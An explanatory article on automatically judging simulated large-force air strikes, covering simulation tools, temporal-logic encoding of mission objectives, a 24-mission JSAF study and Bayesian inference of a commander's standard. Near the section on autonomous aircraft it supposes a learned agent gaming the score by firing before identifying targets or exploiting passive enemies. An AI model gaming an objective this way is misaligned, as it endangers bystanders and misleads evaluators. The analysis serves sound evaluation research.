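# Judging autonomous air-combat behaviour against mission objectives in large simulated missions

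## Simulated air missions and what is judged in them

Air forces use computer simulation to train crews, compare tactics and test equipment, because real sorties are expensive, risky and hard to repeat. A large simulation can run a whole strike without human control, with fighters, bombers, radar sites and missiles on both sides. It records the track of every aircraft and the fate of every missile to a file. Someone must then judge whether the mission went acceptably. In a training exercise, this is usually the mission commander, who designs the scenario and leads the debrief.

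A commander can do this for a handful of runs. For thousands of runs, or for software that changes every week, engineers want a program to judge the results, so they have to express the commander's standard in a form the program can evaluate. This is fairly easy for "destroy the assigned target" but harder for "gain air superiority", and two experienced officers could well disagree about what air superiority requires.

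The work matters most where software may one day fly or fight outside simulation. In *State-Based Model for Validating Autonomous Munition Behaviors*, a thesis on small groups of cooperating missiles, Miller (2021) links trust in an autonomous weapon to its predictability and warns against discovering unexpected behaviour during a live operation.

### Live, virtual and constructive simulation

Military writers sort simulations by which parts are real. Sandia National Laboratories' *LVC (Live-Virtual Constructive)* defines live simulation as real people using real equipment in real places, such as a pilot in a jet who fires imaginary missiles at another jet. Virtual simulation puts real people in simulated equipment, such as a cockpit simulator. In constructive simulation, the people are simulated too. Humans set up the run and may give it orders, but software determines what happens.

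Exercises often combine the three kinds of simulation, so that a pilot in the air and a pilot in a simulator face the same computer-generated enemy. Kim and Hutto (2025) call this combined approach a cornerstone of training, evaluation and mission rehearsal in the US Department of Defense. The categories have no sharp boundaries, because the degree of human participation in a simulation can vary. The scheme also has no name for simulated people operating real equipment. This omission now matters in practice because AI software has flown a real aircraft, the X-62A, which is a modified F-16 fighter.

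Joint Semi-Automated Forces (JSAF), one of three American tools that recur in the literature, is a constructive simulation of whole forces. "Semi-automated" means that an operator can give orders to groups of vehicles while software handles their moment-to-moment movement. In its fiscal 2011 budget papers, the U.S. Navy listed JSAF among the joint training technologies it was working on. Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, used JSAF to simulate a strike with 18 friendly aircraft.

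AFSIM, the Advanced Framework for Simulation, Integration and Modeling, is a Department of Defense framework that engineers use to build scenarios from simulated aircraft, sensors and weapons. Either a program or a person with a flight stick can control an AFSIM aircraft, so the framework supports both constructive and virtual simulation. Miller proposed connecting AFSIM to a separate model of a munition's decision logic, to test the logic under realistic physics before anyone wrote the weapon's final code. NGTS, the Next Generation Threat System, is a US Navy tool that adds friendly and hostile aircraft, ships and ground threats to a simulated battle, either alongside human pilots or with no humans in the loop.

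Other countries build their own simulation tools. *ASA* (Dantas, Costa and colleagues, 2022) describes the Brazilian Air Force's Aerospace Simulation Environment. The paper lists existing tools, including AFSIM, and gives as one reason for building a new one that many of them are commercial products or open only to particular countries. Restricted access also means that few outsiders can rerun published results, because they may not have the tool.

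A simulated mission can be judged afterwards only on what the run recorded. From each JSAF run, Shah and colleagues collected the position, speed, attitude and rates of motion of every aircraft, friendly and hostile, along with its mission phase. For every weapon, they collected the firing time, intended target, detonation time and result. Their list does not include what each aircraft's sensors showed or who told whom what over the radio.

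Saving the state of the simulated aircraft at each step is optional in ASA, though Dantas and colleagues call it essential for later analysis. ASA charges users for processor time and storage, and a kilobyte of saved data costs slightly more than a second of computing. These charges add up because analysts rarely do only one run. They give ASA a scenario template and a list of starting conditions, and the system spreads the runs over many machines. Its analysis library can end a batch early once the chosen measures stabilize. One study that Dantas and colleagues list used 3,729 simulated engagements beyond visual range (fought with radar and long-range missiles, before the pilots can see each other) to train a model for advising when to engage.

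A simulation can still misrepresent war. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024) requires formal accreditation when simulation results replace live data in the most important tests of a weapon system. The models it covers include live, virtual and constructive environments. Accreditation applies to one intended use, so a simulation that is good enough for training pilots is not automatically acceptable as evidence about an autonomous aircraft.

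### What flies the simulated aircraft

Many simulated aircraft with no human at the controls follow scripts rather than being flown by artificial intelligence. A typical script is a behaviour tree, a branching list of conditions and responses that a programmer writes with the help of former pilots. For example, if a missile is inbound, the aircraft turns away; otherwise, if an enemy is in range, it fires; otherwise, it continues along its route. A scripted aircraft can fight competently as long as the script's writers foresaw the situation.

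Other aircraft run deliberative software, which predicts what the others will do, detects when events depart from the prediction, tests several plans in its own fast, simplified simulation, and picks the plan whose result comes closest to its current goal. Learned agents get their behaviour from training, often many rounds of trial and error against a numerical reward, rather than from rules that someone has written down.

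A verdict on a run means something different for scripted agents than for learned ones. If a scripted escort flies into a trap, the cause is the script, the scenario or chance, and a programmer can trace a fault in the script to a specific line, which isn't possible with a learned escort. A learned agent may also owe much of its success against scripted opponents to weak scripts. Shah and colleagues use learning only to assess missions, and they describe no learning agent among the aircraft.

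### Roles and objectives in a large-force mission

A large-force exercise (LFE) is a training mission in which many aircraft with different roles pursue common objectives. The most important example here is offensive counter-air, an attack on enemy air power over enemy-held territory. Escorts are fighters that counter enemy fighters. Aircraft in the SEAD (suppression of enemy air defences) role attack or neutralise ground threats such as missile launchers and their radars. Strikers carry the weapons meant for the target and must deliver them within a set window, called the time on target (TOT).

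Because the roles depend on one another, scoring each aircraft separately can mislead. An escort that chases a distant fighter may raise its own score with a kill but leave the strikers exposed. Similarly, a striker that turns back to save itself may cause the mission to fail.

Shah and colleagues give their mission three objectives: gain and maintain air superiority, destroy the assigned target within the TOT window, and keep friendly attrition, the share of the force's aircraft that the enemy shoots down, to no more than 25%. Each objective needs a different kind of check. Attrition never falls during a mission, so an analyst can read it from the last line of the record. For the target objective, the analyst needs to know only whether and when the target was destroyed. Air superiority has to be maintained as well as gained, so the analyst must check it over the whole mission. It also has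 no agreed measure. It might mean that no enemy fighters are left, that enough of them are gone, or that the strikers could operate without being shot at.

### Writing a standard as a formula

So that a computer can check such objectives, an analyst first chooses propositions, which are statements that are true or false at each moment of the mission, such as "a strike aircraft has been shot down". A small program computes the value of each proposition at every step from the positions and weapon results. The resulting sequence of values is the trace. A specification is a formula over the propositions, and a trace either satisfies or violates it.

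The formulas here are written in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli brought into computer science in 1977. LTL adds operators for time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not" (written ¬). G p, read "always p", is true at a given moment if p holds at that moment and at every later one. F p, "eventually p", is true if p holds at that moment or at some later one. p U q, "p until q", is true if q holds at that moment or at some later one, and p holds at every moment from the given one until then. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the trace's first step.

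Take an invented mission with two strikers, a few escorts and four enemy fighters, and cut it into six steps.

| Step | What happens | D: a striker has been shot down | H: the target has been hit | R: a striker has released a weapon | E: at least half the enemy fighters are down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The force crosses into enemy airspace | false | false | false | false |
| 1 | An escort shoots down one enemy fighter | false | false | false | false |
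| 2 | An escort shoots down another | false | false | false | true |
| 3 | A striker releases its weapon | false | false | true | true |
| 4 | The weapon hits the target | false | true | true | true |
| 5 | A missile brings down a striker on the way home | true | true | true | true |

"No striker is ever shot down" becomes G ¬D. The D column is false from step 0 to step 4 and true at step 5. The formula requires D to be false at every step, so the trace violates it.

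"The target is eventually hit" is written F H. The H column is true at step 4, so the trace satisfies the formula regardless of what happens at other steps.

"No weapon release before half the enemy fighters are down" becomes ¬R U E. E is first true at step 2, and R is false at steps 0 and 1, so the trace satisfies this formula too. If the specification joins all three formulas with "and", the mission fails because of a single entry in the last row.

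Small choices in such formulas can change the verdict. Suppose the striker had released its weapon during step 2, the same step in which the second fighter went down. Under the usual definition of "until", the trace still passes, because R has to be false only before E becomes true. Shah and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which the first condition must also hold at the step when the second becomes true, so the trace fails. How often such ties occur depends on the length of the time steps.

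Suppose the escorts never shoot down the second fighter, and the strikers go home without releasing anything. Nobody broke the ordering rule as stated in English, but the formula ¬R U E is false because "until" requires E to become true at some point. An analyst who means only the English rule should use the weak until, (¬R U E) or G ¬R.

LTL also has no clock or arithmetic. It can express that one event comes before another, but conditions such as "within the TOT window" and "no more than 25%" have to go into the definitions of the propositions, where a reader of the formula will not see them. The result is either yes or no, with no credit for a near miss, although other methods grade how closely a behaviour met its judges' expectations.

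### Checking a run and proving a property

The main use of LTL is formal verification, according to *Lattice Annotated Temporal (LAT) Logic for Non-Markovian Reasoning* (Mukherji, Patil and colleagues, 2025). In formal verification, an engineer writes a mathematical model of a system, and a program called a model checker searches all of the model's possible behaviours. It returns either a proof that none violates the formula or an example of one that does. The check in the table above is much more limited, as it determines only whether the events of one mission met the formula.

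In the toy mission, four propositions can take 16 combinations of values at each step, which makes about 16.8 million possible six-step traces. Because the propositions in the table never turn back to false once they are true, only 2,401 of these traces can occur. The hand check covered only one of those. A real mission has thousands of steps, positions that vary continuously, an enemy who reacts, and missiles that hit or miss by chance.

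One run in which a striker releases its weapon too early proves that the system can do so. Even a thousand runs without an early release would only suggest that the failure is rare, not rule it out.

Some formulas also cannot realistically be proved. No software can guarantee that its side will never lose a striker while an enemy is free to shoot, so a proof of G ¬D would have to assume there was no such danger. Properties that the software itself controls, such as never releasing a weapon without authorisation, are better candidates for proof. For the larger objectives of a strike, an evaluator must mostly rely on recorded runs and decide how many are enough.

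### What "acceptable" can mean

Even if the program has checked the run correctly, it is unclear what a pass or a fail should mean. People may call a mission acceptable because the force achieved its objective, because it followed rules such as staying out of a no-fly zone, or because its decisions were sound given what it knew at the time.

The lost striker in the table shows that the answers can differ for the same mission. Suppose the strikers had two routes home after the attack. On the information they had, the northern route carried a 2% chance of losing an aircraft, while the southern route carried a 10% chance and crossed a no-fly zone. They took the northern route, and an undetected launcher shot down one striker. The force destroyed its target but did not bring both strikers back, although it broke no rule and chose the right route given what it knew.

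In another run, the strikers go south and everyone returns home. All three formulas from the table are true in this run. Although the force has broken a rule and taken five times the risk, a checker that uses only those formulas would rank this run above the other.

One run on each route would reveal little about which is better. With these odds, and if the runs are independent, there is an 88% probability that both end the same way, nearly always with everyone home. In about 2% of pairs of runs, the worse route looks better. Many repetitions are needed to show the difference, and simulation has an advantage over live flying here because an analyst can return to the moment of decision and run the mission forward from there hundreds of times.

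Writing good judgement into the formula as a rule confuses whether a decision was good with whether it satisfied the formula. "No weapon release before half the enemy fighters are down" appears to be such a rule. Thinning out the enemy first is usually wise. But if the remaining fighters are far away and the time-on-target (TOT) window is about to close, the formula will mark an early release as a violation even though it may be the best decision available.

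The problem remains even when an expert judges the runs, if the expert is asked a narrow question. Shah and colleagues had their mission commander decide whether each run had achieved each objective. These verdicts, which they call labels, are a reasonable standard for success. But they do not record whether a failed mission was badly flown or merely unlucky, and a program that learns from them cannot be expected to make that distinction.

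To judge the decision itself, the analyst has to recreate the information the aircraft had. If the reruns keep the hidden launcher in its original position, the northern route will look reckless in every batch because of a threat the strikers had no way of knowing about. A fair test would place the launcher afresh in each rerun, anywhere the strikers' information had not ruled out. This requires a record of their sensor picture and radio traffic at the moment they turned for home, which a file of positions, shots and losses does not contain.

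## Eighteen aircraft in a simulated strike: making the demonstrations and encoding the objectives

The 18-aircraft strike in JSAF came out of a project to help pilots debrief. According to SAM Daily's *Learning for Man-Machine Interoperation and Teaming (LM-MIT)* (2016), a repost of a government notice, the US Air Force awarded the contract to Lockheed Martin on 16 September 2016. The company worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Craven, Oden and colleagues (2019), in *Man-Machine Interoperation in Training for Large Force Exercise Air Missions*, describe how the team produced 24 recorded missions and turned the mission objectives into propositions. They knew of no earlier use of AI to score a large-force exercise automatically. The study predates the flights of the AI-flown X-62A.

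The team wanted to speed up debriefings like those at Red Flag, an exercise the US Air Force has held at Nellis Air Force Base since 1975. Crews from the United States and allied countries fly against a mock enemy in the air and on the ground. After landing, pilots reconstruct their own actions from recordings. The groups then combine these reconstructions into one account of the mission, and the mission commander picks out the points that deserve attention. Each flight lead works out how the pilots in the formation contributed to those points.

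The team built the Mission Analysis and Review System (MARS) to shorten this work. MARS replays a mission on a map with a timeline. In the finished version, a program would divide the mission into phases and propose a verdict on each objective, which the commander would confirm or correct. An occasional wrong verdict would be tolerable because an experienced officer would review it.

Craven and colleagues mention autonomous aircraft only in passing, as possible recipients of feedback alongside human pilots. They neither propose nor test using the verdicts to approve an aircraft or its software.

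### The force and its script

The friendly force had eight escorts, eight SEAD aircraft and two strikers. The escorts were four F-22s and four F-15Cs. The SEAD aircraft were F-16CJs, each with two HARM missiles, which home in on radar emissions. The strikers were F-16s, each with two GBU-31 guided bombs.

Craven and colleagues divide the mission into four phases. In the escort push, the F-15s enter enemy airspace and begin to engage enemy fighters. The F-22s and SEAD aircraft follow, clear more fighters and missile sites, and set up protective patrols. The strikers fly in during the striker push and release their bombs in the time-on-target phase. They then call "Millertime" over the radio, and the other aircraft cover their exit in the egress phase.

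"Millertime" is a contract, a pre-agreed radio call that obliges the other aircraft to act in a set way. Contracts save time in the air because one word replaces a long instruction. They also introduce failures that have little to do with shooting, since a pilot can mishear a call, forget what it means or not act on it.

The team knew of no mission records that it had permission to use, so it made its own in JSAF. Engineers drew starting positions, routes, patrol tracks and targets on the simulated map and gave each aircraft a sequence of tasks. An escort flew in, patrolled and flew out, switching tasks when it crossed a drawn line or when a set time had passed. Most enemy aircraft patrolled throughout, while some joined the fight at a scheduled time.

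JSAF aircraft can react to threats within a task, but the mission's larger decisions were scripted. The simulated escorts did not assess whether the target area was safe enough for the strikers, nor did the simulated leaders decide whether to turn the force around.

### Planting failures

The team consulted a mission commander with Red Flag experience and designed 12 variants of the strike. Something goes wrong in most of them, because a program trained only on flawless missions would have no examples of failure to learn from. The published list labels the variants by letter but skips D and E.

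| Variant | What happens | Failure the designers expected |
|---|---|---|
| A | Escorts or SEAD aircraft miss the "Millertime" call and leave late | Broken contract |
| B | Escorts mistake a "fumble" call for "Millertime"; they and the SEAD aircraft leave while the strikers make a second pass | Broken contract |
| C | The base scenario runs unchanged | None |
| F | The enemy shoots down more than half the escorts, and the force aborts on call | Missed mission objective; contract kept |
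| G | The enemy shoots down more than half the escorts, and nobody calls an abort | Missed mission objective; broken contract |
| H | The strikers circle for about seven minutes and miss the TOT window | Missed TOT objective; contract kept |
| I | The strikers circle, go in too early and come under fire | Missed tactical objective for the escorts |
| J | The strikers circle for about three minutes and still deliver on time | None |
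| K | On a "lean" call, the strikers bend their route away from an enemy patrol | None |
| L | Someone calls "lean", but the strikers do not avoid the patrol | Broken contract |
| M | Escorts or SEAD aircraft shoot down an unidentified non-military jet | Missed objective of 100% valid identification |
| N | The strikers hit the wrong target | Missed target objective and TOT |

The engineers could make the escorts lose by adding enemy aircraft, improving the enemy's skill or position, or lowering the skill of the friendly side. An operator created the abort in variant F by pausing the simulation, ordering every aircraft to leave and then resuming it. The engineers created the missed "Millertime" in variant A by lengthening the patrol time of the escorts and SEAD aircraft, and the wrong target in variant N by assigning the strikers a different ground target.

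These methods produce behaviour that looks right in a debrief. But no simulated pilot in variant A failed to hear "Millertime", and an escort that heard the call and stayed behind to protect a damaged aircraft could leave the same track. The abort in variant F shows what an orderly retreat looks like, but not when software would choose to retreat, which someone testing an autonomous escort would want to know.

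The design also means that every run fitting the description of variant F or G fails the attrition objective, however well the rest of the mission goes. In these variants, more than half of the eight escorts are lost, which is at least five aircraft. Five out of 18 is 27.8%, just over the 25% that the objective allows.

The team planned to run each variant twice, for a total of 24 missions. Someone mistakenly ran variant B in place of the second run of variant A, so the final set had three runs of B and one of A. The team kept all 24 missions and judged that the effect on its model would be negligible. That is plausible for the mission objectives, since the designers expected only broken contracts in both variants. The mistake would matter more in a study of contracts, because it leaves only one example of a missed "Millertime".

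### The commander's verdicts

An F-22 pilot who had served several times as a mission commander at Red Flag reviewed the runs in MARS. He marked where each phase began and ended. For each run, he also filled in a questionnaire on whether the force had achieved its overall objectives, whether the escorts, SEAD aircraft and strikers had achieved their own tactical objectives, and whether the right contracts had been called and followed.

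Each run and its verdicts form a demonstration, a recorded example of acceptable or unacceptable execution. The commander judged what he saw on the replay, so a run with a planted failure was not automatically labelled "failed". This strengthens the data set because the labels record an expert's opinion rather than the designers' intentions.

The team labelled the variants with letters instead of descriptive names to avoid biasing the reviewer, but showed him both runs of each variant one after the other, which may have reintroduced some bias. A reviewer who has just seen strikers bomb the wrong target will probably look for the same error in a very similar mission. He saw the undisturbed base scenario ninth, after eight variants. Mixing the runs would have shown whether he gave similar missions similar verdicts when he could not compare them directly.

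### From objectives to propositions

Craven and colleagues started with four mission objectives, the three that Shah and colleagues use plus suppression of the enemy's integrated air defence system (its network of radars, command posts and surface-to-air missiles). For each objective, they listed the events that a program would look for in the record.

| Objective | Propositions |
|---|---|
| Gain and maintain air superiority | Enemy aircraft losses have reached 50%, 75% or 100%; the enemy has fired at a striker; the enemy has shot down a striker; an area is clear of enemies, with several ways of defining the area |
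| Suppress enemy air defences | Losses of surface-to-air missiles have reached 50%, 75% or 100% |
| Destroy the assigned target within the TOT window | The strikers have released their weapons; both strikers are in the on-target phase; the last munition has hit the correct target |
| Keep friendly attrition below 25% | Friendly losses have reached 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% |

Since LTL has no arithmetic, the team supplied several fixed levels and used a program to find which matched the commander's verdicts. If the 75% level fitted best, the resulting formula would contain that proposition and omit the others. The analyst does not have to know in advance how many enemy losses the commander expects. However, the program can only choose from the listed levels, so it could not identify that the commander's real limit was 60%, or that he did not consider a percentage at all.

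Shah and colleagues define the friendly-loss propositions so that they start true and turn false when losses reach the stated level. "Always" in front of the 25% proposition means that the force never loses a quarter of its aircraft. The enemy-loss propositions start false and turn true when losses reach the stated level, so "eventually" in front of the 75% proposition means that the force shoots down at least three-quarters of the enemy aircraft before the record ends.

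The same percentage of enemy aircraft destroyed can describe very different situations. The scenarios had up to 36 aircraft in total, so the enemy could have had as many as 18, and the engineers made some runs harder by adding enemies. Destroying half the enemy force leaves nine fighters if it started with 18, but only four if it started with eight. A striker pilot would care more about how many enemies survived and where they were than about the proportion destroyed.

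To evaluate the proposition that a striker was "on target", a program first had to assign each aircraft a phase at each moment. There were eight phases, including ingress, orbit, threat avoidance, evasive actions and egress. The team wrote explicit rules to determine the phase from flight data and the mission plan, then checked the results by inspection. If the rules assign a striker the wrong phase, a logically correct formula will still give the wrong result.

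The third objective requires a hit within the TOT window, but none of its listed propositions refers to the window. Weapon release, arrival in the on-target phase and a hit on the correct target can all become true several minutes late, as they might in variant H. Craven and colleagues mention the close of the window when discussing one learned formula, so one of the definitions may contain a time limit that the list omits. If not, a program would have to recognise a late strike from side effects, such as the number of enemies the escorts had shot down by then. MARS displayed the window on its timeline, so the team had the information needed for a direct proposition, "the window is still open".

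### What "prohibitive interference" loses in translation

The target objective refers to a physical event, but air superiority is a judgement about what the enemy can still do. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Smart Book* (2026), a collection of one-page doctrine summaries, describes it as a degree of control that lets a force operate at a given time and place "without prohibitive interference from air and missile threats". It ranks between air parity, in which neither side controls the air, and air supremacy, in which the enemy cannot interfere effectively.

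The definition has hardly changed since the study. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-01, Counterair Operations* (2019) has nearly identical wording, and its *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations*, which covers the 2023 revision, lists no change to the definition. The 2026 text is therefore a fair standard for judging the 2019 propositions.

Whether interference is "prohibitive" depends on what the force is trying to do. The 2019 doctrine explains that the interference to prevent is the kind that would keep friendly forces from creating the effects they want, and it advises commanders to determine the minimum level of control their mission needs. Losing one of two strikers might be prohibitive if the target requires all four bombs but not if two are enough, and a proposition with a fixed percentage doesn't include any information about the target.

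Enemy attrition also measures destruction, whereas the definition concerns interference. Suppose the escorts lure the enemy fighters away and the strikers reach the target unopposed. The force has had air superiority where and when it needed it, with enemy losses of 0%. The 2019 doctrine expressly allows for this, since temporarily degrading an enemy capability may be enough and may take much less effort than destroying it. In Variant K, a small example of this, the strikers fly around an enemy patrol, which is sound tactics, but a formula that counts kills adds nothing to their score for it.

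The error can also run in the other direction. The escorts might shoot down 75% of the enemy aircraft, and a survivor might then shoot down both strikers on their way to the target. The propositions about fire at the strikers would catch this case, and they are closer to the doctrinal idea than the loss percentages are. However, they count a missile that a striker easily evades the same as one that makes the striker drop its bombs early and turn for home.

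A formula that requires the enemy never to fire at a striker is stricter than even the U.S. Air Force's definition of air supremacy, which allows some interference if friendly forces can easily counter it or if it has little or no effect on operations. The commander might well have wanted the stricter standard for this strike. If so, it is a standard for protecting strikers, and calling it "air superiority" could mislead someone who applies it to another mission.

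The threats in the definition include missiles, and surface-to-air missiles can deny control of the air even if the enemy's fighters achieve little. The 2019 doctrine gives the example of the 1973 Arab–Israeli War, when Egyptian missile batteries in the Sinai kept the Israeli Air Force from carrying out its missions with its usual tactics. The Egyptian air force could not interfere with Israeli movements either, so the two sides were at parity. The Israelis broke the stalemate by attacking the missile sites with infantry. Counting Egyptian aircraft losses would not have revealed the missile problem or how to solve it.

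Air superiority also depends on location, since a force can have it over the target for ten minutes and nowhere else. Craven and colleagues listed a proposition for an area clear of enemies, which would have come closest to this part of the definition. Shah and colleagues, who report on the same 24 missions, do not include it, so their version of air superiority covers losses and shots but not location.

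The data would have supported better substitutes. The phase labels marked when an aircraft was avoiding a threat or taking evasive action, so a program could have checked whether the strikers had to do either on their final approach. An analyst could also have run the same script without enemy fighters and compared delivery time, losses and hits to estimate how much the fighters interfered. Someone would still have to decide how much interference is prohibitive, but that decision would be about interference itself.

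Even close allies define air superiority differently. The Royal Australian Air Force defines it as the ability to operate for the desired duration without "effective" interference, a word the Americans reserve for air supremacy. An Australian commander following this wording might fail a run that an American commander would pass. A program trained on only one commander's verdicts would treat that country's definition as a fact about the mission.

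### Failures that no proposition registers

An analyst can use the planted failures to test the encoding by hand, looking in each variant for a proposition that changes when the planned error occurs. This works for the wrong target in variant N, the heavy losses in variants F and G, and the shots at the strikers in variant I, but not for variant M.

In variant M, an escort or SEAD aircraft shoots down an unknown jet that turns out not to be military. The designers expected the commander to mark this as a violation of the mission objective of 100% valid identification. But that objective is not among the four that the team encoded, and none of the propositions covers mistaken shootdowns. The loss would leave every proposition unchanged if JSAF listed the jet as neutral, and would count towards enemy attrition if JSAF listed it as an enemy.

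This is the most serious gap in the list, because shooting down a civilian aircraft could outweigh everything else the mission achieved. The team had thought of this possibility. A partial fix looks simple, since the record includes the intended target and result of every shot. The analyst could define a proposition C, "a friendly weapon has shot down an aircraft that is not hostile", and add the formula G ¬C.

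That formula would detect the bad outcome but not whether the pilot had identified the target before firing. The 2019 doctrine describes combat identification as characterising a detected object accurately enough to support a decision to engage it. A pilot who fires at an unidentified radar contact has skipped this step, even if the contact turns out to be an enemy fighter. To detect this, the program would need sensor and radio records, which the JSAF data lack.

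The broken contracts in variants A, B and L have no propositions of their own either. If the strikers ignore "lean" and the patrol doesn't fire at them, nothing in the list reflects the mistake. The commander did give his opinion of the contracts in the questionnaire. Craven and colleagues say they had planned to include contracts in the evaluation but came to see them as more complicated. A call is something to evaluate, but it also changes what the other aircraft should do. For example, an escort is right to leave after "Millertime" but would be abandoning the strikers if it left after "fumble".

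LTL can express such obligations. If M means "the strikers call Millertime" and E means "the escorts are leaving", then G (M → F E) requires that after every call the escorts eventually leave. The arrow means "if ... then". This requirement is still too weak. In Variant A, the escorts that miss the call still leave eventually, so the run satisfies the formula. The analyst needs a proposition with a deadline built in, perhaps two minutes.

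Shah and colleagues let their program consider formulas that include "if" conditions, but with no G in front of them, so a condition counts only if it is true at the first step of the mission. This suited their experiment on setting a dinner table, where the choice of food was fixed before the start, but a radio call halfway through a strike would not affect the verdict. To judge contracts, they would have to widen the set of permitted formulas as well as add propositions. The call times were available on the MARS timeline.

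The air-defence objective had propositions, but the team could not compute them accurately from the JSAF data and left the objective out of the formula-based scoring. Eight of the 18 friendly aircraft were there mainly to deal with ground threats, and the commander could still judge their work from the replay. The comparison neural networks always predicted "failed" for this objective and were right 58.3% of the time, which implies that he failed 14 of the 24 runs. None of the 12 designs names suppression as an expected failure, so he was probably responding to weaknesses that nobody had planned.

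Better data on missile losses would have solved only part of the problem, because suppression can be temporary. The U.S. Air Force lists jamming a missile site's radars and communications as one way to achieve it. If the site cannot fire while the strikers pass, the SEAD aircraft have succeeded even if every launcher survives. A proposition such as "no working missile site has a striker within range" would fit the task better, but it requires a record of when each site could fire.

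### What would carry over to autonomous aircraft

Most of the propositions do not depend on who flies the aircraft. A program can calculate friendly attrition, for example, from a learned agent's record just as it does from a scripted aircraft's. The phase labels may be less reliable for a learned agent. Earlier in the project, the team trained a model to label the phases of two-aircraft strikes that human pilots flew in a simulator, but it could not use that model for the JSAF aircraft and wrote rules instead. If an AI pilot manoeuvred differently from both the human pilots and the JSAF aircraft, someone would have to check the rules again before relying on labels such as "on target" or "evasive actions".

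The planted failures would also be useful, mainly for testing the checker. Before a test team relies on a formula to judge new software, the team can run it on missions with known errors and see which errors it misses. Doing this with variant M would have required two simulated missions and exposed the identification gap. A larger library of failures could include a friendly-fire incident, a strike in a prohibited area or an unauthorised weapon release.

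The twelve variants, however, cover only errors that experienced people thought of, and a learned agent may find others. For example, most of the enemy fighters in these scenarios stayed on patrol for the whole run, so an agent could learn to exploit their passivity and achieve excellent loss figures that would disappear against an enemy who reacts. The propositions would reflect the good figures without showing the reason for them.

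The gaps also become more dangerous once the score influences the behaviour. The scripted aircraft could not benefit from the missing identification proposition, because the engineers had decided in advance when those aircraft would shoot down the wrong jet. But if a developer trains an agent to satisfy the formula, or keeps the version that satisfies it most often, firing before identifying the target has an advantage. It brings down enemy fighters sooner, and the formula does not penalise shooting down a bystander.

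Craven and colleagues suggest a step in this direction. Besides extending the scoring to other missions, such as close air support and combat search and rescue, they propose software that would generate realistic missions from the encoded description of success. Crews could watch these in a briefing to see how their mission should go. If it used the 2019 propositions, however, the software could generate a strike that meets every encoded objective but also shoots down a civilian jet.

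## Inferring a mission commander's standard from 24 labelled missions

After the simulation work, the team had 24 missions, the commander's verdicts on them, and 11 propositions that a program could evaluate at every step, but no formula for any objective yet. Instead of asking the commander to write the formulas, the team used a program to search for ones that would reproduce his verdicts.

*Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method, Bayesian specification inference, to learn from acceptable examples alone. For the strike, Shah and colleagues extended it to learn from rejected examples as well. For each objective separately, the program gives every candidate formula a starting probability, then raises or lowers that probability according to how well the formula fits the labelled missions. It ends with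 a probability distribution over formulas rather than a single formula.

### The formulas the program can consider

A candidate formula is a list of clauses joined by "and". Each clause requires that a proposition always holds, that it eventually becomes true, or that one event does not happen before another. The team decided in advance that "always" clauses could use only five propositions, the three about friendly losses and the two about enemy attacks on the strikers. "Eventually" and ordering clauses could use the other six, which were about enemy losses and the strike on the target.

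There are 2^11, or 2,048, ways to choose among the "always" and "eventually" clauses. In one version of the method, the ordering clauses arrange the six events into separate chains, with a fixed order within each chain and none between chains. Six events can form 4,051 different sets of chains, so this version has about 8.3 million candidate formulas.

Even so, the template excludes some simple standards. It has no "or" between clauses, so it cannot express "either the strikers hit the target, or the whole force turns back on an abort call", a reasonable description of a well-run mission.

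### The starting probabilities

The program combines two quantities according to Bayes' theorem:

P(formula | missions) ∝ P(formula) × P(missions | formula)

P(formula) is the prior, the probability of a formula before the program processes any missions. P(missions | formula) is the likelihood, which measures how well the formula accounts for the missions and their labels.

The prior gives each "always" and "eventually" clause a probability of 0.8 of belonging to the commander's standard, independently of the others. For the ordering clauses, Shah and colleagues describe three priors: one puts all events in a single sequence, one uses sets of chains, and one uses trees, in which an event must come before everything on the branches below it. They tried the chains and trees on the strike. To build chains, the program shuffles the six events and starts a new chain after each one with a probability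 of 0.3.

Under these settings, the average formula in the chain version has nearly nine "always" and "eventually" clauses and about seven ordering clauses. This is a strange starting point for the friendly-loss objective, which needs only one clause, that friendly losses always stay below 25%. That formula's prior probability is 0.8 × 0.2^10 × 0.3^5, or about 1 in 5 billion. A formula with all 11 "always" and "eventually" clauses and no ordering is about a million times as probable under the prior.

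### What each labelled mission adds

The team used a count instead of a full likelihood, which is the probability of a particular mission if the commander's standard is a particular formula. Calculating that probability would have required a model of how the aircraft, the enemy and chance produce missions.

A formula with N clauses, each either true or false, has 2^N possible combinations of clause values, and only the combination in which every clause is true satisfies it. The team treated all combinations as equally likely, so an accepted mission that satisfies the formula gives the formula a weight of 2^N. A rejected mission that fails the formula could have any of the other 2^N − 1 combinations, so it gives the formula a weight of only 2^N / (2^N − 1).

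| Clauses in the formula | Weight from an accepted mission that the formula passes | Weight from a rejected mission that the formula fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 32 | 1.03 |
| 7 | 128 | 1.01 |

A two-clause formula requires the strikers to hit the target and never be shot down. A five-clause formula also requires them to release their weapons and enter the on-target phase, and requires three-quarters of the enemy aircraft to be shot down eventually. An accepted mission that satisfies both formulas favours the longer one by a factor of 2^5 / 2^2 = 8, while a rejected mission that satisfies neither favours the shorter one by a factor of only 1.29. After ten missions of each kind, the longer formula is favoured by about 83 million to one.

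The commander may not care about any of the three extra clauses. They only have to be true in every mission he accepts.

This preference has a sensible basis. If a friend recommends ten restaurants and all of them are vegetarian, the friend probably has vegetarian restaurants in mind, because ten picks from a broader category would be unlikely to all be vegetarian by chance. But the inference fails if the town has only vegetarian restaurants. In the simulated strike, the script sends the strikers to release their weapons in most variants, whatever the commander thinks of the mission. The likelihood gives weapon release an even chance of happening, so its regular appearance looks like evidence about his standard.

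The count also increases when a formula includes logically redundant clauses. An enemy cannot shoot down a striker without firing at it, so a formula that forbids the enemy to fire at a striker already forbids it to shoot one down. Adding the second prohibition excludes no further missions, but it doubles the formula's weight for every accepted mission. The commander judged that the force had achieved air superiority in 16 missions, so the redundant clause can multiply the formula's weight by 65,536 across them.

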